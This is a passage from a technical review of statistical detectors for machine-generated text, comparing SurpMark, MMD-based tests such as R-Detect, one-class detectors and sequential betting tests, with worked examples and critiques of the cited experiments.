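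The GJS divergence comes from a test that the information theorist Gutman proposed in 1989. Given a sample from each of two unknown distributions, the test decides which distribution a new sequence came from (Zhou, Tan and Motani, *Second-Order Asymptotically Optimal Statistical Classification*, 2018). It computes the GJS divergence between the new sequence and the first sample, and assigns the sequence to the first distribution if the divergence is small enough. According to *Sequential Classification with Empirically Observed Statistics* (2019), this divergence arises naturally when one works out how fast the errors shrink for samples of different lengths.

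Gutman's rule is optimal among rules that are guaranteed, whatever the two distributions are, to reduce one kind of error at least as fast as it does when the sequences get longer. None of these rules makes fewer errors of the other kind for any pair of distributions. But this result only covers a comparison with one sample. SurpMark subtracts two comparisons, so Chen and Khisti instead justify its score as a log-likelihood ratio.

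### The score as a log-likelihood ratio

A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the data are under one explanation than under another. This example uses invented numbers and two levels of token, predictable (L) and surprising (H). In the machine corpus, a surprising token follows 20% of predictable tokens and 15% of surprising ones. In the human corpus, the figures are 28% and 35%. The text being tested has 100 transitions between tokens.

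| Transition | Count in text | Machine corpus | Human corpus | Log of machine ÷ human | Count × log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L to L | 62 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.105 | 6.53 |
| L to H | 18 | 0.20 | 0.28 | −0.336 | −6.06 |
| H to L | 17 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.268 | 4.56 |
| H to H | 3 | 0.15 | 0.35 | −0.847 | −2.54 |

The last column adds up to 2.49, which is the log-likelihood ratio. Since $e^{2.49}$ is about 12, this sequence of levels is about 12 times as probable under the machine table as under the human one. If both sources were equally likely beforehand, the odds are about 12 to 1 that the text is machine-written.

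About four fifths of the evidence comes from the 20 transitions that start at a surprising token. The text followed the recovery pattern, returning to a predictable token in 17 of those 20 cases, which equals the machine corpus's rate of 85%. The two corpora also differ in their overall share of surprising tokens (19% and 30%), so the example does not show how much order alone contributes.

The GJS divergences lead to the same number. Suppose the corpora are very long compared with the text. The mixture $M_\alpha$ is then almost identical to the corpus table, and $(1+\alpha)$ times the GJS divergence approaches the plain divergence of the text from the corpus. Let $n_{ij}$ be the transition counts in the text and $n$ their total, and write $T_{ij}$, $P_{ij}$ and $Q_{ij}$ for the entries in the text, machine and human tables. If each row counts in proportion to how often its level occurs in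 the text, then

$$D_{KL}(T \,\|\, P) - D_{KL}(T \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{ij} \frac{n_{ij}}{n} \log\frac{T_{ij}}{P_{ij}} - \sum_{ij} \frac{n_{ij}}{n} \log\frac{T_{ij}}{Q_{ij}} = -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{ij} n_{ij} \log\frac{P_{ij}}{Q_{ij}}$$

Subtracting one divergence from the other cancels the text's own entries and leaves the average log-likelihood ratio per transition, with its sign reversed. In the example, the divergences are 0.00152 and 0.02646, so the difference is −0.02494 per transition, or −2.49 over 100 transitions.

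The result also holds for corpora of finite length. Chen and Khisti use a generalized likelihood ratio, which does not treat the corpus tables as exact. It compares two ways of grouping the data: the text with the machine corpus, leaving the human corpus alone, or the text with the human corpus, leaving the machine corpus alone. Let $H$ be the entropy per transition of a sequence under the table that fits it best, so that the highest possible log-likelihood of $m$ transitions is $-mH$. The ratio per transition of the text is then

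$$\Lambda = -(1+\alpha)H_{PT} - \alpha H_Q + \alpha H_P + (1+\alpha)H_{QT}$$

where $PT$ is the machine corpus and the text together, and $QT$ the human corpus and the text together. If the mixture pools the actual counts, the GJS divergence from the machine corpus satisfies

$$(1+\alpha)\,\mathrm{GJS}(P,T,\alpha) = (1+\alpha)H_{PT} - \alpha H_P - H_T$$

and likewise for the human corpus. Subtracting one from the other removes $H_T$ and leaves $\Lambda = -(1+\alpha)\,\Delta\mathrm{GJS}$.

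Chen and Khisti state that the two quantities are equal, but by their printed definitions they differ in sign and by the factor $1+\alpha$. The sign doesn't matter once the decision rule is fixed, but the factor matters when texts differ in length. Because $1+\alpha$ equals $(N+n)/n$, the printed score is the total log-likelihood ratio divided by $-(N+n)$. This divisor is nearly constant because $N$ is much larger than $n$, so the printed score reflects the total evidence in a text. With a corpus of 45,000 transitions, the example text scores about −0.000055. Zhou and colleagues, and Chen and Khisti in part of their appendix, define the GJS divergence without the factor, and that version reflects the average evidence per transition. Both versions lead to the same classification at a threshold of zero, but they can rank a long text and a short one differently.

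The formula in the main text of Chen and Khisti's paper does not include a rule for combining the rows of a table, but the appendix weights each row by how often its level occurs. Without that weighting, the 20 transitions from H in the example would count as much as the 80 from L, and the score would no longer be a likelihood ratio.

Real corpora differ less than these invented ones. When two tables are similar, the average log-likelihood ratio per transition is about four times their Jensen-Shannon divergence. If the transition divergence of 0.0017 for GPT-5-Chat on news was calculated with natural logarithms, a typical text of 150 tokens gives a log-likelihood ratio of about 1.0, or odds of just under 3 to 1.

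Chen and Khisti also show that scores approach a normal distribution as texts get longer, and they found no sign of a departure from it in three sets of real scores. Under a normal distribution, evidence of this strength implies an AUROC of about 84%. SurpMark scored 84% on these texts with six levels and 87% with seven. The calculation is only a rough guide, since it gives 83% for GPT-4.1-mini on Wikipedia passages, where SurpMark scored about 70%. Still, it shows why SurpMark can separate two groups of texts fairly well even though the evidence about a typical single text is modest.

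### Why SurpMark looks back only one token

A first-order table records which level follows each level, a second-order table would record which level follows each pair of levels, and so on. With six levels, a first-order table has 36 entries, a second-order table 216 and a fourth-order table 7,776. A test text of 100 to 200 tokens can fill only a small part of the larger tables.

Chen and Khisti tested orders one to four while varying the amount of data. The news texts came from GPT-J-6B and the stories from Gemma-7B. The table gives AUROC in percent.

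| Order | News, 300 reference texts per side | News, 1,200 per side | Stories, 150-token test texts | Stories, 300-token test texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.51 | 86.89 | 90.59 | 94.58 |
| 2 | 81.49 | 82.80 | 89.42 | 92.60 |
| 3 | 74.98 | 75.85 | 88.67 | 91.40 |
| 4 | 64.72 | 73.00 | 62.29 | 68.33 |

First-order tables did best throughout. Quadrupling the reference corpora helped the fourth-order table most, which fits the explanation that this table lacks data. The larger corpora closed little of the gap between the first-order tables and those of orders two and three.

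Chen and Khisti also use information theory to argue for first-order tables. Knowing the level two tokens back, as well as the last one, improves the prediction of the next level by only 0.0076 bits per token for GPT-5-Chat and 0.0045 bits for human text, which they call negligible. These gains are negligible for predicting the next level, but a detector needs the difference between human and machine text, which is also tiny. The transition divergence for GPT-5-Chat on news is 0.0017, smaller than either gain, so longer patterns could still hold a useful signal. The AUROC figures are a better argument for first-order tables, and they apply to short texts and corpora of this size.

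### How many levels, and where to cut them

With too few levels, SurpMark merges transitions that differ between people and machines. With too many, it has too few examples of each transition to estimate its frequency. Chen and Khisti prove that the first error is at most a constant divided by $k$, and that the second is at most about $k^{3/2}/\sqrt{N}$, leaving out logarithms. The sum of the two is smallest when $k^{5/2}$ is proportional to $N^{1/2}$, so the best number of levels grows as the fifth root of the reference length:

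$$k^* = C N^{1/5}$$

Doubling the number of levels would take 32 times as much reference text. The proof does not determine the constant $C$, so Chen and Khisti estimated it from experiments. The best $k$ was 6 with 100 reference texts, 7 with 300, 400 or 600, and 9 with 900, which gives a $C$ of around 0.8. These results are compatible with $k$ growing as the fifth root of the amount of reference text, but five whole numbers between 6 and 9 would fit many other slow-growing formulas. The proof also assumes that no level holds much less than $1/k$ of the tokens. K-means does not guarantee this, since it can put a few extremely surprising tokens in a level of their own.

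Chen and Khisti choose $k$ by trying several values, and 6 or 7 usually works best. The choice can matter a lot. On Wikipedia passages written by Gemini-1.5-Flash, going from seven levels to eight lowered the AUROC from 67.5% to 59.5%. On Wikipedia passages written by GPT-5-Chat, going from six to eight raised it from 68.6% to 74.8%.

They also compared k-means with two simpler ways of setting the boundaries. Equal-width levels each cover an equally wide range of surprisal, and equal-mass levels each contain the same number of tokens. The table gives AUROC in percent.

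| Texts | Levels | K-means | Equal-width | Equal-mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, GPT-4.1-mini | 7 | 80.42 | 80.41 | 71.40 |
| News, GPT-4.1-mini | 8 | 79.32 | 76.20 | 74.22 |
| Stories, GPT-5-Chat | 7 | 82.05 | 62.90 | 84.42 |
| Stories, GPT-5-Chat | 8 | 84.86 | 72.06 | 83.59 |

K-means was always the best or close to it, while each of the others failed badly on one set of texts. A difference of about two points means little here, because k-means with seven levels scored 82.5% on the same kind of news texts in the main experiments and 80.4% in this experiment.

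When Chen and Khisti replaced the GJS divergence with the sum of absolute differences between table entries, the AUROC for GPT-4.1-mini fell from 82.5% to 73.5% on news and from 69.3% to 62.3% on Wikipedia passages, but only from 83.6% to 82.2% on stories. Simple distances like this one treat a change from 1% to 3% the same as a change from 50% to 52%, although the first is stronger evidence.

Accuracy rose steeply up to about 100 reference texts and only slightly after that. The length of the text being tested made more of a difference, with accuracy rising rapidly as the length increased from 50 tokens to between 150 and 200.

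### Results against 13 other detectors

The main experiments used news articles from XSum, stories from WritingPrompts and Wikipedia passages from SQuAD. For each collection, Chen and Khisti drew 300 human texts at random as the human corpus. To make the machine corpus, they gave the source model the first 30 tokens of each human text and had it continue. They produced the test set in the same way from another 150 human texts, and cut each human text and its machine counterpart to the same length. They computed surprisals with GPT-2 Large. They repeated each test on three random test sets and averaged the results.

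On the nine open models, SurpMark was only slightly ahead of Lastde++, the best of the other detectors on average. SurpMark came first on six of the nine models when it used six levels, and on four when it used seven. Fast-DetectGPT did slightly better than SurpMark on Llama-2-13B and Llama-3-8B.

The gaps were wider for the closed models. The table gives AUROC in percent, averaged over the three collections. R-Detect is a statistical test that also compares texts with human and machine corpora.

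| Source model | SurpMark, 6 levels | SurpMark, 7 levels | Best other detector | Fast-DetectGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-1.5-Flash | 74.57 | 75.14 | 74.51 (Binoculars) | 72.49 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 80.25 | 78.48 | 71.64 (R-Detect) | 68.32 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 78.33 | 81.33 | 67.75 (R-Detect) | 43.39 |

SurpMark led narrowly overall on Gemini-1.5-Flash, but the results varied widely between collections. Binoculars beat it on stories by 95% to 87% and on news by 75% to 71%. SurpMark's overall lead came from Wikipedia passages, where it scored 68% and Binoculars scored 53%. For GPT-5-Chat, SurpMark with seven levels led every other detector on all three collections. Its largest lead was on news, where it scored 87% and the next best detector scored 61%.

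SurpMark has to process the corpora before it can score any texts, so it starts out slower than Fast-DetectGPT. In a speed test on one graphics card, its total time, including this processing, was lower after about 300 texts.

### Does this count as training-free?

Chen and Khisti present SurpMark as an alternative to training because it needs only "a lightweight discretization process", whereas some versions of R-Detect tune the parameters of a kernel (a measure of similarity between texts) on the corpora. Their argument is sound as far as computation goes, since SurpMark runs an existing model over 600 texts, clusters the surprisals and counts, and can do the same for a new source model.

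To a statistician, though, SurpMark is a trained classifier with few parameters. It fits one probability model to texts labelled human and another to texts labelled machine, then gives a new text the label of the model under which it is more probable. With seven levels, it estimates 84 free proportions and six boundaries from labelled examples. Zhou and colleagues call the two samples in Gutman's problem "training sequences" and the problem itself binary classification.

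The labels also give SurpMark information that most competing detectors lack. In the main experiments, its machine corpus came from the same source model, collection and style of prompt as the machine texts under test. Fast-DetectGPT uses no such examples. Chen and Khisti also tried corpora on other subjects, which usually lowered accuracy slightly.

A few labelled texts would also have shown when another detector's score needed reversing. On stories, reversing entropy would raise its AUROC from 25% to 75% for GPT-5-Chat and would give 81% for GPT-4.1-mini, compared with 84% for SurpMark in both cases. On GPT-5-Chat's news texts, however, no other detector would exceed 61% in either direction, while SurpMark scored 87%. Learning the right direction could therefore explain much of SurpMark's lead over a score like entropy on stories, but very little of its lead on news. The experiments don't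 include a small conventional classifier trained on the same 600 texts, so they can't show whether surprisal transitions are an especially good use of labelled data.

Mitchell and colleagues objected that trained detectors risk overfitting and that each new source model requires a new detector. SurpMark has few parameters to overfit, and its tables are quick to rebuild. But someone still has to collect suitable human texts and obtain machine texts from a relevant model, so "training-free" fairly describes SurpMark's computation but is misleading about the data it needs.

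*HLD* (Guo, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) goes a step further towards ordinary training. It estimates how likely each word is after the few words before it, using a small human corpus and a small machine corpus instead of a scoring model. It does the same for parts of speech, grammatical relations and meaning. This gives four log-likelihood ratios with the same basic form as SurpMark's, but computed on words and these other features instead of levels of surprisal. A classifier built from decision trees then learns from labelled texts how to combine the four ratios.

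On DetectRL, a benchmark with texts by several source models, *HLD* reports an average AUROC of 99.1% across four models. Binoculars scored 83.3%, but RoBERTa, a standard neural classifier trained on labelled texts, reached 98.2%. A conventional detector with labelled data therefore achieved most of HLD's gain over Binoculars. Comparing SurpMark with such a detector would be more informative than comparing it with more detectors that have no labelled data.

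## Is it better to compare with human texts, machine texts or both?

SurpMark compares each text with a human corpus and a machine corpus, but a detector can also work with only one of them. A detector with only human texts flags any text that differs from them, while one with only machine texts flags any text that resembles them and treats the rest as human. The choice matters most for texts unlike those in either corpus, which the first detector would flag and the second would treat as human.

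| Reference corpus | Text by an unfamiliar kind of writer | Text by an unfamiliar model |
|---|---|---|
| Human only | Probably a false positive | Probably caught |
| Machine only | Probably cleared | May be missed |
| Both | Depends on which corpus is nearer | Depends on which corpus is nearer |

Using both looks best, because the detector then uses only the difference between a text's distances to the two corpora, and a text that is merely unusual will be far from both. The evidence mostly supports this, but the most impressive result comes from an easy test.

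### Maximum mean discrepancy

Several detectors measure the distance between two sets of texts with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It relies on a kernel $k$, a function that scores how similar two texts are. If $x$ and $x'$ are random human texts and $y$ and $y'$ are random machine texts, then

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two human texts have an average similarity of 0.60, two machine texts 0.70, and a human and a machine text 0.55. The squared MMD is 0.60 + 0.70 − 1.10 = 0.20. If both sets came from the same source, the three averages would be equal and the result would be zero.

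The kernel usually works on vectors that a language model computes from the texts. A Gaussian kernel gives two vectors $a$ and $b$ a similarity of $\exp(-\|a-b\|^2/2\sigma^2)$, which is 1 for identical vectors and approaches 0 as they move apart. The width $\sigma$ determines how quickly the similarity falls, so all texts look alike if it is too large, and even similar texts look unrelated if it is too small.

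A two-sample test checks whether the MMD between two sets is too large to be due to chance. The usual method pools the sets, splits the pool at random into two new sets, measures the MMD between them, and repeats this many times. If the original MMD exceeds nearly all the MMDs from the random splits, the test rejects the hypothesis that both original sets come from the same distribution.

A test against only human or only machine texts attributes a text to the same source as the reference unless there is enough evidence to reject that source. A text too short to provide much evidence therefore counts as human when the reference is human and as machine-written when the reference is machine text.

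### MMD-MP and the problem of several source models

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Machine-Generated Texts by Multi-Population Aware Optimization for Maximum Mean Discrepancy*, test whether new texts come from the same distribution as known human ones. They use a kernel that they train on both human and machine texts:

$$k_\omega(x,y) = \left[(1-\epsilon)\,\kappa(\phi(x),\phi(y)) + \epsilon\right] q(x,y)$$

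Here $\kappa$ and $q$ are Gaussian kernels, $\phi$ is a small neural network, and $\epsilon$ is a number between 0 and 1. The inputs $x$ and $y$ are vectors from a fixed language model. Training adjusts $\phi$, $\epsilon$ and the two kernel widths to maximise the squared MMD divided by its standard deviation, because a test detects a difference more reliably when it is large compared with its noise.

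This worked less well when the machine texts came from several models. Maximising MMD pulls all the machine texts together, which is hard when they differ in style, and the MMD became more variable as Zhang and colleagues added source models. Their solution, MMD-MP, drops the similarity between machine texts from the training goal and leaves

$$\mathrm{MPP} = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x') - 2k(x,y)]$$

The kernel then has to keep human texts together and machine texts away from them, but the machine texts can remain scattered. This made the MMD less variable and the test more powerful. The test still uses the full MMD. Later work calls the whole method MPP.

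### R-Detect's relative test

Song, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Kernel Relative Test for Machine-Generated Text Detection*, point out that a two-sample test against human texts flags people who write differently from the sample. Their detector, R-Detect, tests which of two corpora is nearer. Let $X$ be the human corpus, $Y$ the machine corpus and $Z$ the text under test. The null hypothesis is that $Z$ is at least as close to $X$ as to $Y$, and its p-value is

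$$p = \Phi\left(-\frac{\mathrm{MMD}^2(X,Z) - \mathrm{MMD}^2(Y,Z)}{\sqrt{\sigma^2_{XZ} + \sigma^2_{YZ} - 2\sigma_{XZYZ}}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The denominator is the standard error of the difference between the two distances. It includes a covariance, $\sigma_{XZYZ}$, because both distances involve the same text. R-Detect flags the text if $p$ is below 0.05.

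Suppose a text's squared MMD is 0.30 from the human corpus and 0.18 from the machine corpus. If the difference has a standard error of 0.05, it is 2.4 standard errors and $p$ is 0.008, so R-Detect flags the text as machine-written. If the standard error is 0.10, as might happen with a shorter text, $p$ is 0.12 and the text passes as human even though it is closer to the machine corpus.

The formula needs several observations, so R-Detect processes the text sentence by sentence. It treats the sentences as independent, but sentences from one passage share a subject and an author. The p-value may therefore overstate the evidence.

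Song and colleagues call R-Detect non-parametric and zero-shot, but its vectors and kernel both depend on training. The vectors come from a RoBERTa model that OpenAI trained to detect GPT-2's output, and the kernel is a neural network trained on labelled human and machine texts with the MPP objective. One step of that network reduces 51,200 numbers to 300, which would take about 15 million weights in a single layer, compared with the 84 proportions in SurpMark's seven-level tables.

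The kernel seems to matter more than OpenAI's training. In one experiment, Song and colleagues replaced the detector's vectors with those of an ordinary RoBERTa model and trained a new kernel. On texts of 256 tokens from the RAID benchmark, the AUROC stayed at 99.8% for one mixture of source models and fell from 94.4% to 90.4% for another.

### Testing on unfamiliar human answers

For their main experiment, Song and colleagues trained the kernel on HC3, a collection of 24,321 pairs of human and ChatGPT answers to the same questions. They then tested R-Detect on other HC3 answers and on answers to the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. The machine answers to TruthfulQA came from ChatGPT in one setting and from GPT-4 in the other. The table gives the percentage of human samples that each method flagged as machine-written.

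| Method | Kernel | HC3 | TruthfulQA, ChatGPT setting | TruthfulQA, GPT-4 setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sample test, human reference | Learned | 10 | 88 | 87 |
| Two-sample test, machine reference | Learned | 0 | 17 | 83 |
| Both two-sample tests, smaller p-value decides | Learned | 1 | 96 | 100 |
| Relative test | Gaussian, fixed width | 82 | 98 | 92 |
| Relative test | Gaussian, width set from the data | 50 | 100 | 76 |
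| R-Detect (relative test) | Learned | 0 | 0 | 0 |

R-Detect also caught every machine sample. The two-sample test with a human reference flagged as machine-written nearly nine in ten samples from people whose answers differed from those in HC3, an error Song and colleagues had warned about.

But the relative test does not solve the problem by itself. With either Gaussian kernel, it flagged at least 76% of the TruthfulQA human samples. It worked only with the learned kernel, which is not enough by itself either, since the two-sample tests also used it and failed.

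Having both corpora is not enough either. The third method runs a two-sample test against each corpus and uses the smaller p-value to decide. Its AUROC on TruthfulQA was 50–52%, no better than guessing. An unfamiliar human text probably differs so clearly from both corpora that both p-values are close to zero, so comparing them is a poor way to tell which corpus is nearer.

There are several reasons to be cautious about the 0%:

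- **Few trials.** Each figure comes from 50 human samples. Even if they were independent, zero errors in 50 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. They can't be fully independent, because 50 samples of 512 tokens need 31 tokens from each of the 817 questions, and most of TruthfulQA's human answers are shorter than that.
- **Pooled answers.** Because the answers are so short, each 512-token sample must combine many of them. Combining answers averages out the peculiarities of each one, which doesn't happen when a teacher checks one essay.
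- **An unexplained jump.** The human answers and the kernel were the same in both TruthfulQA settings, and only the machine answers changed. The false positive rate should hardly have moved, yet with a machine reference it rose from 17% to 83%.
- **An easy test.** Binoculars, which uses no corpus, also reached an AUROC of 100% on all three sets of 512-token samples, and made no errors with its threshold for low false positive rates.

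Song and colleagues also raised the cut-off for $p$ from 0.05 to 0.9, at which R-Detect flags even texts that are somewhat nearer to the human corpus. It still made no errors. This shows robustness, as they say, but it also means the human and machine samples were so far apart that the experiment hardly tested the p-value.

### Why R-Detect scored only 68% in SurpMark's tests

When Chen and Khisti compared R-Detect with SurpMark, R-Detect's AUROC averaged 68% on nine open models and 70% on three closed ones. The two experiments differ in almost every respect.

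| | Song and colleagues | Chen and Khisti |
|---|---|---|
| Length of test texts | 512 tokens | 100–200 tokens |
| What counts as one text | Answers combined from a shuffled collection | A single passage |
| Human texts | Answers to questions | News, stories and Wikipedia passages |
| Machine texts | Answers to the same questions | Continuations of the first 30 tokens of human texts |
| Source models | ChatGPT and GPT-4 | Nine open and three closed models |

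Both tests included Binoculars, so its results give some idea of how much harder the second test was. Its AUROC fell from 100% to 86% on the open models and 65% on the closed ones, although the scoring models also differed. R-Detect's fell by 32 points on the open models, more than twice as much as Binoculars', and by 30 points on the closed ones. The harder test therefore explains much of R-Detect's drop, and perhaps all of it for the closed models.

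Length probably accounts for some of the rest. A passage of 150 tokens has perhaps six or eight sentences, a very small sample for estimating an MMD. In Song and colleagues' own tests on mixtures of RAID texts, R-Detect's AUROC was 97–100% at 512 tokens and 82–100% at 256. They drew some of the texts for the two lengths with different random seeds, so not all of the difference is due to length.

The kernel could also matter. With a Gaussian kernel, the relative test had an AUROC of 66–92% on TruthfulQA, even with 512 tokens. A kernel trained on ChatGPT's answers may also not suit news stories continued by an older model such as GPT-J-6B. Chen and Khisti's result is therefore compatible with Song and colleagues', but is a better guide to how R-Detect would do on a single short passage.

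R-Detect did relatively well on the newest models, though. On the nine open models, only two of the other 12 competitors scored lower. But R-Detect's accuracy hardly changed on the closed models, while that of most other detectors fell sharply, so it came second to SurpMark. SurpMark and R-Detect were the only detectors that compared each text with both a human and a machine corpus.

### The case for machine texts alone

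In *Human Texts Are Outliers*, Zeng, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that no human corpus can be adequate, because authors, genres and subjects vary too much for a limited sample to represent them. They say machine text comes from a few models that write in similar ways, so a detector should learn what machine text looks like and treat everything else as human.

In the simplest version of their detector, a neural network turns each text into a vector. The average vector of the machine texts, $c$, serves as the centre, and training brings the machine texts closer to it by minimising

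$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \|\phi(x_i) - c\|^2$$

where $\phi(x_i)$ is the vector for machine text $x_i$. The detector classifies a new text as human if its vector is further from the centre than some threshold.

On DeepFake, a benchmark with texts from 27 language models and ten subject areas, this detector had an AUROC of 98.3%, compared with 89.0% for the same network with an ordinary two-class output. On subject areas missing from the training data, the detector scored 97.9%. DeTeCtive, a trained detector that had been close behind on the main test, scored 76.5% on those subject areas.

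Zeng and colleagues support their argument with a theorem. Let $D$ be the chi-squared divergence between the human texts used in training and human texts at large, and let $q_H$ be the share of texts written by people. For any margin $\Delta$, there is a two-class detector whose loss is within $\Delta$ of the best possible on the training distribution but more than $0.9\,q_H(D+1)\Delta$ above the best possible on texts at large. If half of all texts are human and $D$ is 99, the second gap is more than $45\Delta$.

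The theorem proves that such a bad detector exists, but not that training would produce it. The argument also applies to machine text, since a new language model may write unlike all the models in the training data. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, unfamiliar source models were harder than unfamiliar subjects, with an AUROC of 93.4% compared with 97.9%. Their two other versions showed the same pattern.

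Their detector also relies on human texts more than one would expect from the argument. Training gives equal weight to a second goal, a contrastive loss that pushes human and machine texts apart. One of the other versions also uses human texts in its main training goal. The results are good evidence for treating the two classes differently, but they don't show that a detector can work without human texts. The method trains a network on hundreds of thousands of texts, so it is a trained detector.

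Zeng and colleagues also measured how far apart the texts are, using cosine distance (one minus cosine similarity).

| Average distance | DeepFake | RAID, with altered texts |
|---|---|---|
| Between machine texts | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Between human texts | 0.47 | 0.87 |
| Between human and machine texts | 1.60 | 0.79 |

Human texts are more scattered than machine texts in both collections. In RAID, they are further from each other than from machine texts, so a detector that compared only average distances would place a typical human text nearer to the machine corpus.

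MMD avoids this mistake because it takes the spread of each corpus into account. With cosine similarity as the kernel, the squared MMD between a set of new texts and a corpus is twice the average distance between them, minus the average distance within the corpus, minus the average distance within the new set. The last term is the same for both corpora, so it can be left out. For new human texts like those in RAID, the result is 2 × 0.87 − 0.87 = 0.87 for the human corpus and 2 × 0.79 − 0.19 = 1.39 for the machine corpus, so the human corpus is clearly nearer. The variety of human writing is therefore a reason to collect a broad human corpus and does not by itself justify leaving it out.

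Human writing may also not always be more varied than machine writing. MMD-MP assumes nearly the opposite, that human texts form one population and machine texts form several. Both can be true of particular collections, since human answers from one website may be quite uniform while the output of several models may be more varied. Zeng and colleagues' distances also come from a network trained with a contrastive loss, which changes how far apart texts lie, so they are weak evidence about writing in general.

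### The case for human texts alone

A practical advantage of a human corpus is that it can be used without knowing or having access to the source model. *Online Detection of LLM-Generated Texts via Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting* (Chen and Wang, 2024) uses a pool of human texts to judge a source that keeps publishing, such as a news site or a social media account.

Running an ordinary detector on every text from a source and accusing the source after the first positive would be unfair. With a detector that correctly classifies 99% of human texts, this would lead to false accusations against 63% of human sources within 100 texts, and nearly all of them eventually.

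Chen and Wang's method instead plays a betting game that starts with a wealth of 1. In each round $t$:

1. It takes the next text from the source, $y_t$, and a random text from the human pool, $x_t$.
2. It scores both with an existing detector, such as Fast-DetectGPT, and computes the difference $g_t = \phi(x_t) - \phi(y_t)$, where $\phi$ is the detector's score.
3. It updates the wealth to $W_t = W_{t-1}(1 - g_t\theta_t)$, where $\theta_t$ is a bet chosen before seeing the difference.
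4. It adjusts the next bet according to the results so far.

If the source and the pool have the same average score, no betting strategy can expect to make money. Ville's inequality then guarantees that the chance of the wealth reaching $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$, however long the game lasts, so the method can check the source after every text. To keep the false positive rate at or below 5%, the method flags the source when the wealth reaches 20. If each text raised the wealth by 3%, that would take 102 texts.

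Texts by two groups of people rarely have exactly the same average score, so Chen and Wang allow a difference of up to $\epsilon$. They compared a pool of 500 BBC articles from XSum with a source that published either human-written news from the official website of the 2024 Olympics or imitations by three Google models. They first set $\epsilon$ to the actual difference between the two human collections. The false positive rate then stayed below the chosen level for all ten scores they tried, and with the best scores, they identified machine sources after about 100 texts.

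In practice, nobody knows that difference in advance. When Chen and Wang estimated the settings from the first few texts, most scores computed with GPT-Neo-2.7B still kept the false positive rate within the chosen limit, but detection took about 300 texts. With some other scores, including those of two trained classifiers, the rate exceeded the limit. The estimated maximum difference in score was too small, so the wealth could become negative and Ville's inequality no longer applied.

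Their estimate of $\epsilon$ has a more basic problem. They repeatedly split 20 XSum articles into two random groups and doubled the average difference between the groups' mean scores. This measures how much small samples from XSum vary, which isn't directly related to how much Olympic news differs from BBC news. Estimating that difference would take known human texts from the kind of source under test.

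If $\epsilon$ is too small, collecting more text makes the method more likely to wrongly flag human writing. The method is guaranteed to eventually detect any difference in average score larger than $\epsilon$, whatever the cause. It will therefore eventually flag a human source that differs from the pool by more than $\epsilon$, for the same reason that the two-sample test flagged the human answers in TruthfulQA.

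## How much does accuracy change when the reference corpus changes?

Changing the reference corpus can reverse the verdict on the same text. In the earlier two-level example of SurpMark's score, a text had 100 transitions between predictable (L) and surprising (H) tokens. Its log-likelihood ratio was about 2.5, or odds of 12 to 1 that a machine wrote it. Suppose we replace only the human corpus with one of smoother prose, in which a surprising token follows 21% of predictable tokens instead of 28%, and 16% of surprising tokens instead of 35%. These numbers are invented, like the earlier ones.

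| Transition | Count in text | Machine corpus | Smoother human corpus | Count × log of machine ÷ human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L to L | 62 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| L to H | 18 | 0.20 | 0.21 | −0.88 |
| H to L | 17 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.20 |
| H to H | 3 | 0.15 | 0.16 | −0.19 |

The log-likelihood ratio falls to about −0.1, so with a threshold of zero the same text now counts as human.

Changing the reference corpus affects the ranking of texts less than it affects whether they are classified as human or machine. The next table gives scores against three pairs of corpora for the first text and for a second one, which is typical of the original human corpus and has 50, 20, 20 and 10 transitions of the four kinds. In the last pair, the machine corpus is also smoother, and surprising tokens follow 14% of predictable tokens and 7% of surprising ones.

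| Human corpus | Machine corpus | First text | Second text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 2.49 | −4.57 |
| Smoother | Original | −0.09 | −0.76 |
| Smoother | Smoother | −2.78 | −10.10 |

The first text looks more machine-like than the second in every row, but their scores fall on opposite sides of zero only with the original corpora. AUROC depends only on the ranking, and TPR at a fixed FPR uses a threshold that can change with the corpus, so neither measure would show the changed verdicts in the lower rows.

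### SurpMark with corpora from another genre

Chen and Khisti tested mismatched reference corpora on three kinds of text from the DetectRL benchmark: Yelp reviews, WritingPrompts stories and arXiv abstracts. They compared each kind first with human and machine corpora of the same kind, then with corpora of the other two kinds.

| Test texts | Reference corpora | AUROC (%) | TPR at 5% FPR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
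| Reviews | Reviews | 90.18 | 62.67 |
| Reviews | Stories | 88.31 | 66.00 |
| Reviews | Abstracts | 85.48 | 66.67 |
| Stories | Stories | 81.32 | 56.00 |
| Stories | Abstracts | 76.48 | 50.00 |
| Stories | Reviews | 82.17 | 57.33 |
| Abstracts | Abstracts | 86.69 | 50.00 |
| Abstracts | Stories | 86.40 | 55.67 |
| Abstracts | Reviews | 86.54 | 60.00 |

The six swaps lowered AUROC by 1.8 points on average and by 4.8 at most. The lowest AUROC, 76.48% for stories with abstracts as the reference, is still well above the 70.20% that Fast-DetectGPT scored on the same stories. With 150 human and 150 machine texts, an AUROC near 85% has a standard error of about 2 points. The difference between two corpora tested on the same texts has a somewhat smaller standard error, so the two losses of nearly 5 points are probably real, but the other changes are too small to interpret.

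The TPR at 5% FPR rose in five of the six swaps, by as much as 10 points. A real benefit from a foreign corpus would be surprising, and the sample is small enough that chance could explain much of the rise. With 150 human texts, a 5% FPR allows only seven or eight false positives, so a few unusual texts determine the threshold. Each machine text changes the TPR by 0.67 points. Sampling the machine texts alone gives a standard error of about 4 points, and sampling the human texts adds to it. Chen and Khisti report standard deviations of only 0.2 to 0.9 points for the matching corpora. These are too small to include this sampling variation, so their repeated runs probably shared most of the test texts. Part of the rise could still be real, because a foreign corpus may rank the most machine-like human texts better and the rest worse. The TPR figures are too noisy to show that foreign corpora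 help, or to rule out a loss of several points.

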